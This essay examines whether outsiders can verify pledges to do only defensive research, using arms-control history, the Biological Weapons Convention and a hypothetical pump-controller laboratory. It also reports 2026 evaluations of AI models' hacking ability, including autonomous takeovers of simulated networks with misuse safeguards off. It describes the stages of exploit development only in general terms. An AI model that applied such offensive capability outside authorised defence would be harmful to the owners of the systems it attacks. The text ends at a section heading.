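# Can outsiders verify a pledge to do only defensive research?

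## What a defensive-only pledge promises and what checking it involves

A defensive-only pledge is a public commitment to do research only for protection, and never to build or use means of attack. Governments have made such pledges about germs and poisons, and technology companies have made them about breaking into computers. In a typical case, a security laboratory announces that it looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that weaken a program's security, only so that the program's makers can fix them. To confirm that a flaw is real, the researchers often write an exploit, which is working code or a set of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. An intruder could use the same exploit. To check whether the announcement is true, an outsider, meaning anyone who does not answer to the laboratory, has to decide what to look at.

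### Purpose, activity and result

A defensive-only pledge can cover the purpose of the work (why the laboratory does it), the activity (what it does, and how much of it) or the result (what it keeps, shares or uses afterwards). President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, which confined US biological research to defence, was a pledge about purpose. An AI company that releases a powerful hacking model only to selected defenders makes a pledge about results. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which the companies in its Project Glasswing use for cyber defence, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group.

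Imagine a laboratory of thirty people that studies the software controlling pumps in waterworks. It promises to look for flaws only to get them fixed, and to attack only pumps on its own test bench, with a limit of twenty models a year. It also promises to report every flaw to the maker within a week, to delete each exploit once a fix is out, and to share neither flaws nor exploits with anyone else.

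The limit on activity is the easiest to check. An outsider can count the pumps, read the purchase records and compare the network logs with the list of tests, all without knowing anyone's motives. The promise about results can be checked only partly. If the laboratory lists forty reports, the pump makers can confirm that they received all forty and when. But they can't know about a forty-first flaw that the laboratory never reported. An exploit also fits on a memory stick, so an empty folder is weak evidence that the laboratory deleted it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about large-scale computing, that it takes fewer checks to verify how someone used the machines than to verify that nobody used them in a particular way.

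Purpose is the hardest thing to check. An outsider can ask who pays for the work, who chooses the targets, and whether the exploits do more than a demonstration needs. Code that hides its own traces looks suspicious, though an honest laboratory might write it to test an alarm. *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same obstacle under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons and has no standing inspection system. Co-author Matthew Shearer points out that many parts of a weapons programme may look essentially identical to legitimate research, and that intent separates the two. An outsider cannot observe intent and has to infer it from activity and results.

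### Five steps, from the wording to the response

Much of the practice of checking such promises comes from arms control, where verification means gathering evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping its commitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, divides the work into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Checking a research pledge depends heavily on the laboratory's own account of its work, so a slightly different division is more useful: defining what counts as defensive research, declaring the work, observing it, inferring compliance and responding to a breach.

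Defining the line means writing down which acts keep the promise and which break it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats clear definitions as one of the keys to verification. It says a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single banned object is a violation. That encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to ban a whole class of American and Soviet missiles instead of allowing each side a few. A defensive-only pledge usually lacks this advantage. If the pump laboratory may write exploits for defence, an inspector who finds an exploit there can't conclude from that alone that the laboratory broke its pledge.

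The laboratory then declares its projects, equipment and staff, and the exploits it holds. Outsiders can test this declaration, and a false entry counts against the laboratory whatever the motive. Declarations tend to far outnumber the visits that test them. In the first eleven months of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged over 1,700 notifications, while the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17.

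Observation provides evidence that does not depend on the declaration. Satellites provide much of this evidence for missiles, but research leaves little to photograph. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and cautions that some are not ready for use.

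Someone must then judge from this evidence whether the laboratory has complied. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the analysts, who sort and compare the evidence, from the political leaders, who decide whether it amounts to a violation. Edward Ifft's paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, lists who decides whether an activity is illegal as one of three fundamental questions about verification. If a company writes its own pledge and names no judge, the company decides. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) proposes a scale that runs from compliance, through "in process of building compliance", to purposeful non-compliance, because some states fall short for lack of means. A laboratory with gaps in its records would fall somewhere in the middle, which is fair if it was merely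 careless but could also help a dishonest laboratory avoid a finding of purposeful non-compliance.

The response to a violation matters because discovery alone may not deter anyone. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that a violator fears the victim's reaction and weighs the loss from it against the gain from cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes this passage to support its complaint that the United States had detected Soviet violations but failed to react effectively. A state can respond to a violation by protesting, building up its own forces or leaving the treaty. An outsider may have little recourse beyond publicity when a company breaks a voluntary pledge, unless a contract or law makes the pledge enforceable.

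### Monitoring and transparency

Monitoring means collecting evidence without judging whether the pledge has been kept. A camera over the test bench monitors the laboratory, and verification begins when somebody compares the footage with the pledge. Transparency means disclosing information, such as a yearly list of the flaws the laboratory found, but the laboratory chooses what goes on the list. Anastasia Malygina, another of the experts in Lele and colleagues, says that transparency may rest on voluntary declarations, whereas verification requires mandatory and systematic reporting, typically with a check that the reports are correct and complete.

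Shearer is stricter about the word "verification" and says people should use a different one where there is nothing specific and concrete to verify. For the BWC, Shearer proposes writing concrete duties into a protocol, such as national laws, declarations and routine inspections, and verifying those as a stand-in for compliance itself. This is workable, but the pump laboratory could file every form on time and still hold a private stock of exploits. UNIDIR warns that a violator could misuse verification this way to claim a "clean bill of health".

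### Four degrees of outside access

What an outsider can find out depends heavily on how far inside the laboratory lets that person come.

| Outsider | What the outsider can examine | What this would yield at the pump laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of public material | Publications, job advertisements, makers' security notices | The flaws that the laboratory reported, but no count of the others |
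| Auditor of documents | Records that the laboratory hands over | A comparison of its exploit inventory with the makers' receipts, if the records are complete |
| Visiting inspector | Premises, equipment and staff, for a limited time | A count of pumps, interviews, and files that the inspector picks at random |
| Embedded assessor | Systems and meetings, through continuing access comparable to that of staff | A view of projects as they change direction, within whatever limits the laboratory sets |

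People using only public material can detect a good deal when violations leave visible evidence. UNIDIR's best example is Landmine Monitor, a consortium of non-governmental organisations whose researchers gather facts about compliance with the treaty banning landmines, including in countries that never joined it. Such groups can publish immediately and without diplomatic caution, but because they rely on open sources, their information may be wrong or incomplete. Landmines injure people and block fields, but an unused exploit has no visible effects that a reader of public material could find.

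Visiting inspectors often work under managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets while still showing compliance. The host may cover equipment, switch off certain computers, or admit inspectors only to designated areas, perhaps chosen at random. These rules suit a missile base better than a software laboratory, where the only useful evidence may be on a computer the host has switched off.

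The INF Treaty set an arms-control precedent for the embedded assessor by allowing each side to keep a continuous monitoring post at one of the other's missile assembly plants. Those monitors stood outside the plant and watched what came out, whereas an assessor inside a company can follow the research before it yields a finished product.

### What some actual pledges cover

Thirty-four technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018. Its central promise of restraint reads: "We will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere." This rules out helping with certain attacks, but it does not limit research or the writing of exploits. It also does not mention private clients or cover attacks on targets that are not innocent, and the text does not define "innocent."

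Later descriptions of the 2018 commitment word it differently. In April 2025 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord summarised it as a commitment "to not participate in offensive cyber operations", which is much broader. The Tech Accord's website describes it as "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment", which makes compliance depend partly on what the signatory knew. In August 2026 the Tech Accord said that technology companies should not conduct offensive operations or retaliate against attackers, but it distinguished this from disruption led by a government under clear legal authority, possibly with private technical help. A signatory that helped an army break into an enemy's command network would, on a plain reading, keep the 2018 promise but break the 2025 version, and it could perhaps defend itself by citing the August 2026 distinction. An outsider would have to choose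 which version to check before looking at any evidence.

The 2018 text contains one undertaking relevant to checking, a transparency commitment that the companies will "report publicly on our progress". The Cybersecurity Tech Accord had about 150 signatories by June 2026. The "No offense" section of the annual report it published that month describes the group's part in the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative against the misuse of commercial hacking tools, but not any signatory's own conduct. In that process the group had urged governments to make sure that their oversight bodies are independent and to adopt a standard reporting format, though it does not ask its own members to do either.

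Other texts sound like pledges of restraint but don't commit anyone to it. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter in August 2026. In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they ask AI companies for money, responsible access to models, and investment in authorised testing and private disclosure of flaws. The signatories don't promise to refrain from anything, so outsiders have no breach to detect. Treaties contain firmer promises, but they too differ in how compliance is checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has declarations and routine inspections, while the BWC has no inspectors.

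### How much checking is enough

No degree of access would let an outsider certify that the pump laboratory has never cheated, partly because an inspector who opens only some of the files can miss a violation. If the laboratory has 200 project files, one of which describes work meant for attack, and an inspector opens 20 at random, the chance of finding that file is 20/200, or 10%. To raise the chance to 95%, the inspector would have to open 190. If ten of the files describe such work, the chance that 20 openings turn up at least one is 1 − C(190,20)/C(200,20), or about 66%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. A large violation is therefore far easier to catch than a small one. The real odds are worse in both cases, because the laboratory may not have declared every file and the inspector may not recognise offensive work on reading it.

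Arms controllers therefore ask for something less than proof. According to the preface to a verification study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, total certainty is unobtainable, and the question is what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. The Congressional Research Service recounts that during the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lax. They worried that the Soviet Union might break provisions of no military consequence and that tolerating this would harm the United States politically, so they wanted "effective" verification that would catch those breaches too. In practice the two standards were much alike. Paul Nitze, defending the INF Treaty in 1988, claimed "high confidence,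 not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States seeing some sign of it.

Imperfect checking is still useful because a violator cannot be sure of escaping it. It is also much cheaper than continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world, and UNIDIR considers declarations, data analysis and random inspections sufficiently effective. How much checking is needed also depends on trust. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons had no detailed verification measures. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, explained that neither side had an interest in evading a text that merely codified reductions both had already announced. A company could defend an unchecked pledge in the same way, but the defence would hold only as long as the company's interests stayed the same.

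When applied to research, adequate verification means detecting a breach that matters while someone can still respond. If the pump laboratory reports a flaw three days late, it has broken its promise but probably harmed no one. Passing a working exploit to an attacker is a breach that matters, and outsiders would need to detect it before the attacker uses the exploit. Yearly inspections would be adequate for missiles, because a missile force takes years to build and a few extra missiles may change little. But they could come months too late for an exploit, since it takes seconds to copy and one copy can be enough for an attack.

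## Why defensive research produces offensive capability

Defenders need to know how an attack works, and what they learn can also help an attacker. They also have to test their protection, which usually means attacking it. Even insiders can find it hard to separate the two kinds of work. In 1969, when the United States still had offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, a Defense Department official had to say what share of the research was offensive. The official replied that this was difficult to quantify, since much of the work contributed equally to defence and offence. The arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg recounts the exchange in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (2004).

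### One vaccine technique, three kinds of programme

Leitenberg's most detailed comparison concerns a way of making vaccines. Scientists insert some genetic material from a dangerous virus into a mild one. The mild virus carries it into the body, where the immune system learns to recognise the dangerous virus without being exposed to it. Civilian researchers use similar carriers in cancer research and gene therapy.

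Scientists at VECTOR, a virology institute in Siberia, made such a carrier in Soviet times. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet weapons programme, told the US Senate that the purpose was to develop weapons and the vaccine was a cover story. VECTOR's officials said they wanted a better vaccine because the existing ones protected poorly or had side effects. Leitenberg is reasonably certain that a Soviet weapons project of this kind existed, but thinks the two claims alone can't settle the dispute.

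The laboratory work could not settle the question either, because Western defence laboratories were doing much the same work. Joel Dalrymple of USAMRIID, the US Army's medical institute for infectious diseases, used the same carrier virus in vaccine research in the 1980s. Dalrymple travelled to Novosibirsk, about 20 km from VECTOR, to discuss the work, and VECTOR scientists came to listen. British and German researchers also used the technique. Alibek's evidence was instead a claim to know what the Soviet experiments were for, based on having been in office when they were planned.

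Leitenberg concludes that nobody could tell offensive, defensive and civilian projects apart by looking at each in isolation. Features of a whole programme were more informative. For the United States, these included the size of its chambers for testing airborne agents, the experiments done in them, and its continued production of small amounts of dried anthrax.

In an earlier study, from 1970, Leitenberg had noticed a problem with relying on the whole programme. His judgement of a single project depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's programme. This is circular, because an observer who suspects the programme will find its projects suspicious and may then count them as evidence against it.

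Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto, who suspected that US biodefence had gone beyond defence, reviewed 329 projects funded by the Pentagon between 1980 and 1986. They selected the 86 that seemed most explicitly offensive and judged that 23 of these could help produce agents that defeat vaccines. Leitenberg points out that a biodefence manager would defend such work by saying that a country has to know whether an attacker could get around its vaccines. Leitenberg also tried repeatedly, without success, to find out what criteria Piller and Yamamoto had used, so the count of 86 shows little more than how the projects looked to two readers who were already suspicious.

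Suspicions can also be mistaken. In June 2001 a group called the Sunshine Project accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because one of their bacterial strains was resistant to antibiotics. The strain already had the resistance genes when it came from a Swedish laboratory. The genes were markers, which biologists routinely use to see which bacteria have taken up new DNA. The group later said that an aggressive intention could "surely be excluded".

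### Where Huxsoll thought the paths divide

In 1989, Colonel David Huxsoll, the director of USAMRIID, offered the US Congress a simpler way to tell defensive research from offensive research. He said that vaccine research and weapons research begin with similar laboratory techniques and then diverge. Vaccine developers weaken or kill the agent and follow US Food and Drug Administration rules. Weapons developers try to make the agent more harmful and produce far more of it than a vaccine needs. They also have to keep it stable, spread it and deliver it to a target. Huxsoll said that the BWC clearly prohibited this later work on weapons.

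The scheme appeals to outsiders because it relies on what people do to the agent, which leaves traces in a laboratory, and much less on why they do it. But Huxsoll also seemed to rely on the programme's intent, and on whether it had laboratories of the highest containment level, when Senate staff asked further questions.

Some later US work counted as weapons work under the scheme. Around 1992 two chambers began operating at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland for studying how explosive and other devices release dangerous microorganisms into the air, beginning with harmless substitutes. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects, including the reconstruction of a Soviet bomblet. In 2002 an army centre at Edgewood sought a contractor to develop and operate devices for dispersing powders, liquids and microbes. Leitenberg finds that US biodefence was doing or planning at least two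 kinds of work that Huxsoll had called prohibited, most clearly work on methods of dissemination. The Pentagon had to clear Huxsoll's testimony in advance, so Leitenberg asks why its position had apparently changed.

The official justification for such work was threat assessment, which means building or modelling a means of attack to learn how to defend against it. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had already argued in the 1980s that the United States must test its protective systems against known or suspected Soviet agents to be sure they work. This is a serious argument, since a detector tested only on harmless substitutes may fail on a real agent. Defenders of threat assessment compare it to testing a bulletproof vest, which requires a bullet. Leitenberg answers that bullets already exist and nobody prohibits them, whereas threat assessment lets a laboratory produce whatever an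 attacker might theoretically develop.

Even studies that involve no weapon can produce offensive capability. At the end of 2001 a senior Pentagon official called for research on how agents would spread through a city centre and inside a closed building. American researchers had sought similar information during the offensive programme, when they studied how vulnerable the country was to attack. The new research would help planners place detectors and organise evacuations, but, as Leitenberg says, an attacker could use the same information.

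Huxsoll's scheme distinguishes a vaccine developer from a weapons developer quite well, but it works badly for a laboratory that tests defences, because testing leads even an honest laboratory into work on the weapon side. An outsider who finds such work has good reason to ask questions, but cannot yet conclude that the laboratory has broken its pledge.

### What an attacker gains at each stage of software research

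In software the overlap lasts longer, because defenders commonly go through most of an attack before they fix anything. Suppose, for example, that a researcher at the imaginary pump laboratory from the previous section is examining the program that controls a pump.

The researcher first finds that the program accepts messages longer than the memory set aside for them. Anyone who learns of this flaw no longer has to search for it. If the program's maker does not know about it, no fix exists, and security researchers call the flaw a zero-day.

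Next the researcher reproduces the flaw by writing a message that crashes the program every time. This shows that the report isn't a false alarm. The message is already enough for some attackers, since a crashed controller may stop the pump.

The researcher then shows that the flaw is exploitable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, treats this as a separate skill from finding flaws. In the pump example, it means working out which message overwrites the memory so that the controller runs commands the sender chooses. An attacker gains most at this stage, because the result is a working tool that even someone who doesn't understand the flaw can use. But the defender also has a reason to make this tool, because a manufacturer with a hundred reported flaws needs to know which ones an intruder could use, and a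 working exploit is the most convincing evidence.

The maker now writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The patch protects every pump where it is installed, but attackers can compare the old version with the new one, see which lines changed and often work out what was wrong. They no longer have to find the flaw themselves, and they can attack any pump that still runs the old version. A waterworks may leave the old version running for months if installing the patch means stopping the pump.

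Finally, the laboratory or the maker publishes a notice to tell owners to update. The notice names the product and the affected versions, and sometimes describes the flaw. Attackers read these notices too, so the effect of publishing depends on whether owners install the patch before attackers turn the notice into an exploit.

Some tests of AI models come close to measuring the attackers' speed in this race. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, contains 898 real flaws in web-browser code, the Linux operating system and other programs. The model receives a description of each flaw, much as an attacker would from a detailed notice, and has to use the flaw to run code of its own choosing. Standard protections are switched off, so a high score overstates what the model could do to a well-maintained system.

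### What AI has changed

Epoch AI tried to establish whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected defenders, was the leap in hacking ability that Anthropic had announced. It reached different answers about exploiting flaws and finding them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics who had found the two models nearly equal were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models were close to the maximum score.

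The benchmarks in this index measure attack much more than defence. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence, and it tests whether models can write rules for detecting intrusions. None tests whether models can write patches. The index is good evidence that AI has become better at attacking, but it cannot show whether AI has improved as much at fixing vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI counted published vulnerabilities because the best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These increases may overstate how much the models improved. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had just offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws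 if someone had spent as much on running them.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One library proves little about software in general, but this result is a useful check when interpreting the rise in published vulnerabilities, because the earlier tools had already searched curl's code.

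Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's improvement in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Both seem to come partly from its skill at writing exploits, which lets it check a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. So at least part of the model's usefulness to defenders came from its ability to attack.

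Later models have gone further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network in these tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, by December. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own.

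EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

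Thesis9 also lists the conditions that made the task easier. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released version. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

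Newer evidence also comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. It describes FrontierCyber, a test suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty ratings are probably rough. Each task also has a concrete security objective, which may require exploiting a flaw as well as finding it. Even so, the success rate at least doubled at every difficulty level below the highest, and Epoch AI's June doubt about progress in finding flaws looks weaker for the models of late 2026.

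### Distinguishability and integration

Biology and software are extreme cases of a more general problem. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost every technology has military and civilian uses, yet states have limited some weapons and not others. They attribute the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, verifying an agreement requires close inspection.

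Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines what else an inspection reveals. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and commercial products. Combining the two properties gives four situations.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
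|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Agreements are easiest to reach. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | States need intrusive inspections but can accept them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | States restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence. Example: warships | States need inspections but cannot accept them, a "dead zone" for agreements. Example: cyber weapons |

Arms limits can become easier to agree when military and civilian technology become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites.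 The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on their missiles. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that emphasised how far the missiles and space rockets had diverged.

By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on space. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk of revealing information.

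Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed category over time. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They assigned the categories and judged the outcomes themselves, which weakens the evidence. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, though it isn't clear that any government wanted such a treaty. The rocket and satellite cases are more convincing, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same.

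Biotechnology since 1953 is in the dead zone. States did agree on the BWC, but without any means of verifying it, and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that others found hard to detect. Chemistry also has few military uses and many civilian ones, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain in their online appendix that the chemical industry was already heavily regulated by the 1990s and had few valuable secrets left for an inspector to see, whereas biotechnology companies had many.

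Cyber weapons since 1969 are also in the dead zone. Defenders and attackers use the same network scanner, Nmap, and a company that wants to test its own network needs the attackers' latest exploits. AI was not among the 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe only predict that it will fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of its purpose would lie deep in the code and states will use it for almost everything. The cyber tests of 2026 fit this prediction, since the ability that helps a company rank its flaws can also be used to break into its network.

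A defensive-only pledge is harder to check than the agreements in this theory, which separates military from civilian uses. An observer can tell a warship from a cargo ship, but not whether the warship is meant to defend a coast or attack one. The pump laboratory is entirely civilian, and whether its exploit serves defence depends on how someone later uses it. Inspecting the laboratory also creates a risk, because an inspector who reads its exploits learns how to attack every unpatched pump.

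For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on regulating behaviour, which has visible effects, instead of limiting what others may develop or possess. They admit that this approach lets a state respond only after the damage is done.

### Defensive work that helps attackers little

Defensive research varies in how much offensive capability it produces. The Sunshine Project argued that all vaccine work includes an offensive capability, because a government planning to use biological weapons would first want to protect its own troops. Leitenberg rejects this as tendentious. A vaccine may make an attack less risky for the attacker, but it doesn't supply a weapon. Still, a plant that makes vaccines by growing live pathogens and then killing them looks much like a weapons plant from the outside. Leitenberg considers the volume of production a critical clue, since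 vaccines require much smaller volumes than weapons.

Comparing the old and new versions of a piece of software can reveal the flaw that a patch fixes, but this helps an attacker less as more owners install the update. Memory-safe programming languages reveal less than patches do. They stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it, which would have prevented the flaw in the pump controller. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Neither method gives an attacker a tool, although a programmer who rewrites an old program in a memory-safe language, or tries and fails to prove it correct, may discover a flaw that is still present in thousands of machines.

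A laboratory that promised to do only this kind of work would be much easier to check. If the pump laboratory pledged to write new controllers in a memory-safe language and keep no exploits, any exploit in its files would break the pledge, as it would under a complete ban. But the laboratory could not show a waterworks whether an intruder can take over the pumps it already has, and those pumps may stay in service for decades.

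## Rules that try to separate defence from offence

Governments have generally allowed defensive work that could also help an attacker, and written rules to stop it from becoming preparation for attack. A purpose test permits or forbids an activity according to what it is for. A control list names items, such as a type of software, that nobody may export without permission. Other rules depend on who will receive an item and how they will use it. To apply these rules, an outsider needs evidence about the purpose of the work, the item or the recipient.

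### A treaty that bans purposes

Article I of the BWC sets a purpose test. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep any germs or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

An outsider would have to find out which agents a laboratory holds, how much of each, and what the work is for. The agents and amounts are physical facts, but Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limits to compare them with. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, limits quantities of some chemicals. So the outsider also has to decide, for example, how much anthrax a vaccine project could justify.

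Article I does not mention research either. It bans development, and *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out that diplomats have never agreed on a precise boundary between research and development.

Britain had wanted the ban to cover research. On 10 July 1969 the minister Frederick Mulley told Parliament that he had tabled a draft convention in Geneva, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. The draft required members "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents or weapons. An earlier British working paper had proposed checking compliance by giving civil health authorities access to any research that might lead to accusations. International investigators could examine that research if required, and the public could see as much of it as military and commercial secrecy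 allowed.

The research ban would still have depended on purpose, because "aimed at production" describes what the researcher intends. A laboratory that made a germ more dangerous to test a vaccine could have said that it had no plans to produce anything. The access described in the working paper would have been more useful to an outsider.

American and Soviet diplomats wrote the text that states eventually accepted, and they left out the word "research". On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted its version of the *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted an identical one. Leitenberg reports the omission but doesn't give the diplomats' reasons. Britain refused to sponsor the draft, according to a *Financial Times* headline from the next day, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons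 Convention negotiations*. The headline doesn't show whether the missing research ban was the reason.

### The exception in the American pledge

By then the United States had already decided that its own pledge allowed some offensive research. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (November 1969), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, recorded President Nixon's decision to confine the biological programme to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunisation and safety measures. The memorandum also stated that this did not preclude research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required".

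Officials knew the boundary was unclear. In late October a review group of the National Security Council had asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to the Office of the Historian's summaries in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. According to the study behind the decision, which Leitenberg quotes, even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research. The study described the difference as one of emphasis, with a defensive programme concentrating on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one on mass production and on turning agents into weapons. To apply this test, an outsider would have to see enough of the whole programme to compare how much effort went into each kind of work.

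The exception was also secret, because the memorandum was classified Top Secret. Nixon's public statement on the same day restricted research to "defensive measures", so an outsider who discovered Americans studying how to spread a germ would have judged them by a stricter rule than the one they were working under. Both versions were still in circulation decades later. In January 2002 a Defense Department press statement declared that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969". The memorandum ordered a yearly review of the programme, but by a committee of senior officials, not outsiders.

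In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk objected that distinguishing defensive from offensive research by intent alone invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, who administered the Defense Department's biodefence programme, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to develop. Both may have been right, since a ban on all offensive aspects would have ruled out realistic tests of defences, but the rule as written lets the laboratory decide which tests are necessary.

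The ambiguity also weakens accusations against other countries. In May 2002 John Bolton, a US under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but offered no evidence. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, explained that Cuba had the capacity for such research. Leitenberg responds that every country in Europe very likely has the same capacity.

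Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open. In October 2002 the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research organisation, arranged a tour of nine facilities. These included only five of the eleven relevant institutes Cuba had listed under the BWC, and the organisers did not intend the visits as thorough inspections. In 2004 Bolton admitted the intelligence was problematic but still called Cuba a threat. Even a thorough inspection could hardly have settled the dispute without agreement on which findings would indicate offensive work.

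*Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), a paper for a competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes extending the purpose test to more kinds of work. It argues that the BWC's implicit focus on disease leaves gaps. For example, bacteria can corrode steel pipes and concrete without making anyone ill, and a hacker could alter an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machines make DNA that encodes a toxin. The paper would therefore expand the definition of a biological agent to cover harm to essential materials. It would also expand the definition of a weapon to cover digital systems and computer code, including code designed to disrupt the production of a critical biological commodity such as a vaccine.

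These changes would make it clearer that the treaty covers such attacks, but they keep the words "for hostile purposes". In 2018 a student team in Bielefeld set out to engineer bacteria that recover copper from electronic waste, and acknowledged that someone could misuse such bacteria to destroy working electronics. Under the wider definition, an outsider would have to judge the purpose of recycling projects like this one. They would also have to judge the purpose of an exploit for a vaccine plant's controls, which a researcher might write to warn the manufacturer. Borkar and colleagues ask how the intentions of a clean-up laboratory could be gauged under the BWC if it was secretly turning a plastic-eating fungus into a weapon. They also recommend requiring suppliers of high-risk microbes to check their customers and monitor where the microbes go, which would give outsiders more to examine.

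### "Intrusion software" on a control list

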